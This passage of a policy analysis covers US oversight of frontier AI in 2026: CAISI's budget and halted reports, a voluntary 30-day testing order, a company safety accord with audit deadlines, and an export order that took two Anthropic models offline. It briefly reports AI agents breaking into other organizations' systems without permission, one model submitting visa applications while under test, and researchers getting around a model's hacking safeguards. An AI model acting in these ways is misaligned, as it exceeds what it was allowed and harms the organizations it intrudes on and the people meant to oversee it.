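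The critics' worry is reasonable, but the center already had little independence. No statute protects its director or its findings, and the White House had removed Burns before anyone reported the new arrangement. There is also some support for closer ties to the White House. In June, CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Fable 5 model days before the government forced it offline, but its findings seem to have had little effect on the decision, which a handful of the president's advisers fought over. A direct line to the White House might have given those findings more influence.

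A testing body can be close to political leaders and still be useful to the public, as Britain's is. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and developers' own safety documents describe flaws that her institute found. So whether unwelcome results still become public is a better test of the American arrangement than how close the center is to political leaders. The center's annual appropriation was still $10 million when the Associated Press story appeared.

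### What the center stopped publishing

On June 10, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. Later accounts made the halt sound wider. Transformer wrote that the administration had stopped the center's "model assessment reports", and the Associated Press wrote in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research".

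Taken literally, both descriptions are too broad. NIST has posted several pieces of the center's work since then:

- an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16
- an account of a joint exercise with UK AISI
- an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, which came out on August 14
- a set of practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating AI
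- draft guidance on measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do, with comments due by February 22, 2027

Public reporting on the capabilities of leading American models seems to have stopped. The two later assessments of individual models on NIST's list are both of Chinese models, and the AI Action Plan specifically encourages CAISI to publish such assessments. The loss to the public is harder to judge. In the year before the halt, NIST's list shows evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek but none devoted to a single American model, so the order may have blocked reports in preparation more than it ended a regular series.

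The pattern fits commercial and diplomatic interests better than security concerns. A report that a Chinese model is weak or insecure helps American companies sell theirs, and a report that an American model is dangerous hurts their sales. Security is a reasonable argument for secrecy, since a detailed account of how well a model hacks could help people who want to use it for hacking. But the argument applies at least as strongly to an open-weight Chinese model, which anyone can download and whose safeguards are easier to remove.

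The halt also fits poorly with the administration's own budget request. In April, the administration asked Congress for $5 million for the center to research and publish evaluations of frontier models and to promote AI that protects free speech and "American values". Two months later, the center was ordered to stop publishing some of those evaluations. In August, members of Congress began asking about the change.

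### What $15 million buys

Trump signed the fiscal 2026 spending law on January 23, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Federal Budget IQ, which follows federal spending, quotes the statement that Congress attached to the law. NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI, which tests frontier models. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center had also received $10 million in each of the two previous years.

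CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal agencies' technology. The loan added $5 million a year in fiscal 2025 and 2026, bringing its total funding for 2026 to about $15 million.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has published the most detailed estimate of what the center needs. It assumes technical staff earn $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. Benefits, offices and other running costs bring the full cost of each employee to about $350,000, in line with NIST's usual ratio of full cost to salary. At that price, $15 million pays for 42 people ($15,000,000 ÷ $350,000 = 42.9), with nothing left for computing, contracts or grants.

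IFP estimated the cost of two versions of the center. The limited version, at $26 million a year, could run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks and write baseline standards, but would have little time to work with industry or foreign governments. The fully equipped version, at $84 million a year, could do all the work the AI Action Plan assigns it. It would test more models more often, work closely with the intelligence agencies, and help run a center where banks and utilities report AI-enabled attacks so that others can patch the same flaws.

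The equipped version's four workstreams cost $52 million. The other $32 million pays for leadership, support staff, overhead, outside contracts and computing. IFP gives most of these as percentages. Overhead adds 10 percent to pay, then contracts and grants add 10 percent of the new sum and computing adds 8 percent of it. The total is therefore pay × 1.10 × 1.18, or pay × 1.298. A total of $84 million implies about $64.7 million in pay, which is $12.7 million more than the workstreams cost.

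| Part of the $84 million budget | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards, working with industry | $10.2 million |
| **Four workstreams** | **$52.0 million** |
| Leadership and support staff | about $12.7 million |
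| Overhead | about $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants | about $7.1 million |
| Computing | about $5.7 million |
| **Total** | **$84 million** |

The last four amounts are approximate reconstructions. They imply one leader or support worker for about every four other employees, but IFP says it assumed one for every six to ten, so it probably divided the money somewhat differently in its spreadsheet.

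CAISI has limited resources today. If it divided $15 million by the same percentages, it could pay 33 people, including managers and support staff, and would have about $1 million a year for computing. By comparison, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a single hacking benchmark in July.

IFP's figure could be too high or too low. It applies one pay rate to all staff, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers, who would need special pay rules to earn more than the ordinary maximum. IFP also expects building tests to take the most work at the start, after which staff could move on to running them. IFP checked its staffing against UK AISI's, so the similarity between its total and the British budget does not independently confirm the figure.

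### The money on offer

The administration's fiscal 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million, roughly the cost of IFP's limited version. The House paper describes an increase of $16.053 million, along with 34 new AI positions. In *NIST Budget Update*, NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) give the new total as $28 million. The difference appears to come from $947,000 of adjustments to NIST's existing AI programs, which they count as part of the center's increase and the House paper does not.

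The administration prepared this request before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The administration also wanted to cut NIST's total budget from $1,847 million to $854 million. Much of that reduction comes from ending one-time local projects that members of Congress had added, but the cut would still be 28 percent without them. CAISI would grow while NIST's laboratories shrank, including some that it relies on for help with standards and cybersecurity.

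The House Science Committee offered less. In June it unanimously approved a bill to write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The figure comes from a procedural rule that, according to Transformer, stops new bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million, the amount in a broader bill he has drafted. FedScoop reports that he proposed an amendment for that sum but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needs. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment.

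A $20 million authorization could even make CAISI harder to fund. If it became law, the 1837 House rule would let any member object to the extra $7 million in the president's request. The House can get around such objections, but a bill meant to strengthen CAISI would still have given the center's opponents another chance to cut its funding.

| Annual amount | Where it comes from | Most people it could employ at $350,000 each |
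|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 28 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half of the loan | 42 |
| $20 million | House bill | 57 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited center | 74 |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 | 77 |
| $84 million | IFP's equipped center | 240 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's preferred figure | 285 |

None of the larger sums has reached the center. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026 without a full-year spending law, so agencies are running on a stopgap that expires on December 11. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reported on November 19 that negotiators had not settled the final levels. A stopgap normally continues the previous year's rate, so CAISI's current appropriation is still up to $10 million a year. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026. Unless Commerce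 has replaced the loan or has some of it left, the center now has a third less to spend than it had in the summer.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the fields the committee wants NIST to support, and the Senate's bills generally keep civilian research funding near its 2026 level. The House bill would cut funding for NIST's laboratories from $844 million to $725 million. Under that bill, any extra money for CAISI would have to come from another NIST program.

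Federal agencies could also increase CAISI's funding without waiting for Congress. According to IFP, NIST's leaders have wide discretion over roughly 70 percent of a research account worth about $1.1 billion. Raising CAISI's funding from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9 percent of that flexible money. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-time expenses, and other agencies could buy tests from CAISI or lend it staff. Taking the full $69 million from NIST's other research would hurt that work, especially if Congress cuts the account. But a commerce secretary who considered frontier testing urgent could have doubled CAISI's budget without waiting for anyone else.

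Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said it was hard to recruit people who could easily earn more in the private sector, and he wanted to attract them for "tours of duty". Some good people will accept federal pay for two years, and a larger budget would at least give them enough colleagues and computers.

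### Six times or eight times

The two usual comparisons with Britain disagree because they use different American budgets. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, counting the loan in a CAISI budget of $15 million, which implies almost $90 million a year for UK AISI. The Associated Press gives CAISI's budget as about one-eighth of the British one, counting only the $10 million appropriation, which implies about $80 million a year. "Eight times" is the better description now that the loan period is over.

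UK AISI has almost six times the federal center's funding and more than three times its staff, so it can spend up to twice as much per employee on pay, computing or outside research. Britain's government is much smaller than the US government, and IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of public spending that Britain devotes to AISI.

The results are visible in the safety documents that developers publish with their models. Transformer found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. This is suggestive but not a fair count of what each body found, because CAISI shares its results in confidence and a developer may have fixed a flaw without naming who reported it. Still, UK AISI gets early access to the most important American models,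 though it has no power to compel American companies to provide it.

### Would money matter without legal power?

Transformer argues that raising CAISI's budget, even to the British level, might not give it the authority to do its job. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told the publication that with $20 million the center could do roughly what it does now, "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

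That is probably right for $20 million, but the British example counts against it as a general claim, because UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either. UK AISI has enough staff to find flaws that developers want to know about, which gives them a selfish reason to keep cooperating, and it works with agencies that can act on what it learns, such as the National Cyber Security Centre. This may also be why OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A company that gets expert testing at public expense, with the results kept confidential, has little to lose from a better tester. More money would also let CAISI do more work on open-weight models, which it can test without anyone's permission.

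Legal power matters most where a developer's interests differ from the public's. A company in a hurry can give testers only a few days with a model, or only an early version of it. More money and staff would not entitle CAISI to see a prototype kept for internal use or to stop a release after a bad test result.

Within the government, the larger budgets go to agencies with legal powers. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested an extra $215 million for BIS, the export control office, 13 times the increase it sought for CAISI. This would nearly double BIS's budget to $450 million. BIS polices trade in every kind of sensitive technology, so the two do not compete directly for the same work. But BIS can stop a shipment or a model, while CAISI can only give advice, which is easier to postpone.

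Power over companies would not have solved CAISI's problem in June 2026 either, when it had apparently tested the model in question and officials made the decision largely without it. To solve that problem, the center needs standing inside the government, including a director who stays, a recognized role in decisions, and findings that the White House cannot quietly shelve. A statute could provide some of this without giving CAISI any authority over developers. The bill that the House Science Committee (2026) approved would make the center permanent, but it leaves the question of additional powers to a possible study by the Commerce Secretary, whose department already controls the center.

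## The voluntary testing framework and company accord of 2026

CAISI can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and the Trump administration's wider policy in 2026 was also voluntary. In June the president invited developers to share new models with the government before release. In August officials finished a framework for doing so, and in September six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. Companies are not legally required to share their models or comply with the accord.

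### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day invitation

The administration had considered something stricter. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), reports in early May suggested that Trump might order some form of government clearance for new models. That would have been a sharp change for a White House that had prioritized rapid innovation to beat China.

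Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked parts of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, links the delay to reported calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and other technology leaders. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with outside partners, while some industry officials wanted 14. The order Trump signed on June 2 set the limit at 30 days. The draft had also left the commerce secretary out of the consultations.

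The text that the White House published lays out a procedure with four stages:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, with the help of a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
2. If the model counts, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The government has to protect the company's secrets.
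3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that the people who run important systems can repair them first.
4. The developer releases the model to everyone else when it chooses. As Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes, the government gets no power to approve or block a launch.

This is roughly what Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April, except that the government now has a role. The rest of the order has the same purpose. It gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

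The design is a sensible way to give defenders a head start, but it does much less to establish whether a model is safe. Models don't have to reach a minimum score, and the benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside the program. The procedure also starts only when a developer requests it, and no rule requires developers to do so.

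For a company that does ask, the main drawback is delay. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that public release usually comes after the partner phase, so the wait can last longer than a month. Even a short delay cuts into the few months in which a model can earn money as the best on the market.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the framework with developers. On August 4, companies went to the White House to review the framework, which was still a draft. They included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller developers, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) adds Google and connects the talks to recent incidents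 in which models went out of control.

The White House did not plan to publish the result, and only the companies invited to take part would know the details. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) described the meeting as an attempt to end confusion about how the government would treat frontier models, and reported that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy. Officials finalized the framework later in August, but CBS News reported on September 10 that they had still not released it.

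There is a good reason to keep the test questions secret. A published hacking benchmark would show attackers which skills the NSA considers most dangerous, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. That reason doesn't apply to the length of the review, the agency in charge, or what officials do about an alarming model. Congress and the public need to know those things to judge whether the program works, and small developers need to know them to plan a release.

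Secrecy also weakens the only enforcement a voluntary program has, which is the risk of public embarrassment for breaking a promise. If outsiders don't know what the companies agreed to, or which of them took part, a company can drop out without the public noticing.

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House and posted the text of the agreement on Truth Social, his social network. The agreement is known by two titles, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has one page of text and one page of signatures, by Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

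Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each company should establish:

- **Internal controls** that monitor a model's abilities and its alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways.
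- **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** that assesses the controls as well.
- **An independent committee of the board of directors** that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord goes further than the June order because it covers biology and chemistry and applies during training, so it includes models that a company never releases. The clause about hacking was a response to a series of incidents at three signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed one incident.

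The four layers closely resemble the way American public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a federally supervised board inspects the accounting firms, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord has no equivalent of either. Accountants also share rules for what counts as correct accounts, whereas AI auditors have no settled standard for a safe model. For now they can mostly check whether a company follows its own procedures, which could be poor.

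The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes differing reactions to the accord on the day. Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg used almost the same words as Amodei, according to Duball.

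Trump also signed an executive order that day making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). His science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Researchers normally use the term for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, so the accord's title is easy to misread. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that it refers to AI in general. The order cannot reword existing statutes, and Trump has called on Congress to adopt the new term in law.

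### The case for cooperation

The June order attributes the country's lead in AI to the talent of American developers and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The administration sees advanced AI as a defense in itself. It argues that the country is safest when the best and most secure models reach hospitals, banks and the military quickly, and that a licensing system would slow this down. At the September event, Vice President JD Vance defended the same preference for working with companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

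Trump also told reporters that the models are very complex and hard for an outsider to inspect. He said the developers' own engineers know the most, so the government should rely on them and punish people who misuse the technology. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch offenders. The June order tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

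House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier report by a House task force on AI. If lawmakers' ideas can go out of date that fast, a statute could too, and it would be much harder to replace than a one-page accord.

The point about timing is strong. The Biden order's computing thresholds were crude from the start, and companies can revise a voluntary standard at their next meeting. The point about expertise is weaker, because the accord itself depends on outsiders being able to examine a developer's controls, and Britain's testers regularly find flaws that developers missed.

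Prosecution works against a criminal who uses AI as a tool, but computer-crime law generally requires intent, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. In most of the incidents that led to the accord, as in this one, a developer lost track of its own model and there was no human attacker to arrest.

### The SI Force and its deadlines

The September accord had no dates. The SI Force, which Jay Clayton chairs as Director of National Intelligence, was assigned to add them. Clayton knows the accounting model well because he once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission.

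The force acted before it had a charter. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported on October 13 that an Anthropic incident had prompted the force's first "action". A State Department spokesman said that a model under test had submitted visa applications. The force formally adopted its charter two days later, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force also told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

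No statute requires a frontier developer to answer such a demand from the SI Force. But the warning came from an administration that had used an export order to take two of Anthropic's models offline in June, so a company would be unwise to assume it could refuse without consequences. This kind of pressure can work quickly, but it is unpredictable because a company cannot look up what counts as a failure or what will follow from one.

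On December 3 the force and the companies agreed on dates for the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes as nonbinding. The White House posted the commitments on X that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them, with SpaceX in place of xAI, which it now owns:

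| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

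The dates make compliance with the accord easier to check. On January 1, a reporter or senator can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and any company that cannot will have missed a deadline it publicly accepted.

But audits have no completion deadline. A company could hire a firm on December 31, never receive a report, and still have met every deadline in the table. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because companies must hire auditors a month before they must have the standards that the auditors are supposed to check. That could be useful if the auditors help improve the standards, but they would then be partly judging their own work.

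There is also no penalty for missing a date, and no one is responsible for telling the public whether the companies kept their word. The SI Force may well ask the companies about this in private. The companies choose and pay their auditors, and the listed commitments don't require them to publish the findings. Even the unpaid team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had to accept OpenAI's limits on what it could examine.

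### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The accord is the second set of promises that AI companies have made to a president. In July 2023 Biden announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Others signed later, for a total of 16. The eight commitments included testing models before release (partly with independent experts), protecting unreleased model weights from theft, reporting publicly on what models could and could not do, and helping users recognize AI-generated content. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented them as a step toward an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The order followed within months, but Trump later revoked it, and the legislation never passed.

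In 2025 researchers published a study of how well the 16 companies had kept these promises. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon), which all scored at least 60 percent.

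The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, which have both signed the new accord. The other five therefore averaged about 54 percent (16 × 17 ÷ 5).

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. A company that protected its model weights well but never described its security would score zero. Meta has also published the weights of many of its models, so it has fewer to protect from theft. Some later signatories, such as Adobe and Palantir, are not mainly developers of frontier models, so parts of the rubric may fit them poorly. Still, the study shows that companies did not reliably publish evidence that they were keeping their public promises. The commitments never required them to do so, and outsiders often could not tell whether a company had broken a promise or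 had kept it without saying how.

The 2026 accord adds a board committee and an outside auditor who examines a company's controls as well as its models, and the December agreement adds deadlines. xAI, which never signed the 2023 commitments, is now included. But Microsoft and Amazon, which were among the best performers in the study, are not among the accord's six signatories. The four layers also contain no promise to report publicly on a model's abilities and no specific promise about protecting weights, the commitment on which the companies had done worst. The accord therefore provides for more checking inside companies than the 2023 commitments did, but less public disclosure.

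### A two-company example

A simple game theory model shows why a company might break such a promise even if it wants everyone to keep it. Suppose two developers have each promised to audit their models. If both do, each earns 10. If both skip the audit, each earns 8, because accidents and public distrust hurt the whole industry. If only one skips it, that company saves money, launches sooner and takes customers from its rival, so it earns 12 and the rival earns 6.

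| What the company does | It earns, if its rival audits | It earns, if its rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 10 | 6 |
| Skips | 12 | 8 |
| Skips and pays a certain penalty of 3 | 9 | 5 |

Without a penalty, a company earns more by skipping, whatever its rival does. It earns 12 instead of 10 if the rival is careful, and 8 instead of 6 if the rival is careless. Both companies therefore skip and earn 8, although each would have earned 10 if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

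A guaranteed penalty of 3 for skipping the audit reverses the choice. Skipping now earns 9 against a careful rival, compared with 10 for auditing, and 5 against a careless one, compared with 6 for auditing. Both companies therefore audit and earn 10, and neither pays the penalty. One reason a company might sincerely lobby for a rule that binds it, as OpenAI has done, is that the rule also binds its rivals.

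The penalty deters skipping only if inspectors catch violations often enough. Skipping gains a company 2 whatever its rival does. If inspectors catch a share *p* of violations, the expected penalty is 3 × *p*, which exceeds 2 only when *p* is greater than two thirds. If they catch half, the expected penalty is 1.5, so the company still skips, because skipping against a careful rival brings 10.5 on average, 0.5 more than complying.

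A larger penalty can make up for weak monitoring, but it has to grow quickly:

| Share of violations caught | The penalty must be more than |
|---|---|
| All | 2 |
| Two in three | 3 |
| One in two | 4 |
| One in four | 8 |
| One in ten | 20 |

A company is deterred by the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a government needs to plan incentives and monitoring capacity together. A heavy fine does little if the agency in charge has too few experts to recognize a sham audit. Even excellent inspectors do little if they cannot penalize anyone. The accord has no formal penalty, so it creates no formal deterrent, however likely a company is to be caught.

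Companies do face the temptation in the example. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives pushed for faster testing months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the tests went ahead without adequate security checks. Staff had raised concerns, but the company overlooked them.

### What the example leaves out

Real companies have a reason to keep a promise that carries no fine: their reputation, which matters most when they deal with each other repeatedly, as these six do. Suppose one company skips an audit, and its rival then stops auditing for good. The first company gains 2 once (12 instead of 10) and loses 2 in every later round (8 instead of 10). The next round cancels its gain and every round after that leaves it worse off, so a company that cares about the next few years should audit. But the rival can respond only if it finds out about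 the skipped audit. Reputation, like a fine, fails when skipping goes undetected, so companies need some way to see each other's results.

Customers could also change the numbers. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts may refuse to buy from a developer that cannot show an audit report, so the company that skips would lose sales and no longer earn 12. Huang made this argument at the White House, saying that "safety is how trust is earned". It is more convincing for companies that sell to large businesses than for those with millions of individual users, who will probably never read an audit. Investors may apply similar pressure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu.

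Legal liability doesn't depend on a monitor in the same way, because serious accidents often become known without one. After the Hugging Face break-in, a legal group and a law firm filed a class action against OpenAI under a California computer-crime law, arguing that the agents' autonomy is no defense. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws apply. That uncertainty could make a company more careful, or it could make the potential cost too hard to estimate to affect a launch date. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants strong liability together with regulation, because the public now bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

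A voluntary promise can create some liability. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue a listed company over false statements. A company that announced an audit and never held one might face either kind of case. It is unclear whether the FTC would bring one. Duball noticed that Trump left the FTC out when he named the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

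Finally, companies may keep a weak promise because they want to avoid a strict law. The accord's reference to future legislation is a mild threat of such a law, but Trump still opposes regulation and Congress has not agreed on any. A harsh statute would also apply to all six companies, so if one company brought it about by skipping an audit, that company would bear only part of the burden.

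## The June 2026 export order that took two models offline

Ten days after Trump invited developers to share new models voluntarily, his administration used export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. Chow (2026) called the order the first export control to target specific AI models in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*.

### From release to shutdown

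On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Project Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, cites a person close to the company who said the government had also approved the release.

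Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had labeled the company a "supply chain risk". More recently, they had clashed over access to the earlier Mythos model. Officials approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic then told the government it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out, and therefore before anyone had found a fault in it.

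Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

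The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came without warning and with a 90-minute deadline. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a Politico account in which a senior White House official called the export order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. Both accounts could be true, since a company that considers a flaw minor may well resist withdrawing its main product within an afternoon.

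Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by 10 p.m. both models were offline worldwide. Amodei called Lutnick that night after realizing the letter would have this effect. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### Why a ban on foreigners shut out Americans

Export controls usually concern goods that leave the country, such as advanced chips, but the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, also cover intangible technology and source code. Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the United States counts as exporting it to that colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign.

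Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get an export license before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

Suppose a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle uses a coding tool that sends her requests to Fable. If access to the model counts as an export, Anthropic exports it to Canada whenever she uses the tool. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not prevent this, because she is in the United States. Anthropic would have to know the immigration status of every user, including people who reach the model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that even automated agents could cause a violation by passing a foreign employee's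 request to the model.

The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so its only safe response was to cut off access for everyone. With a few months' notice, it could perhaps have built a service for verified Americans. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

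### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by June 14. That day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA said its changes were not good enough, a US official told Axios.

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could use it too. In the letter allowing this, Lutnick noted Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" and reserved the right to change the license requirements later, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to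 companies and agencies after block*. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, almost three weeks after the shutdown.

Anthropic had paid for this partly in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that stops the technique Amazon reported in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company also made several promises, some of which continued earlier work:

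- to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during testing
- to report serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse quickly
- to provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research
- to help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry

Anthropic no longer needs a license, so these commitments are not license conditions. Lutnick's public notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, gave BIS's evaluation of the current risks as the reason for lifting the controls. But Commerce can send another letter, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep the commitments.

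### The legal basis

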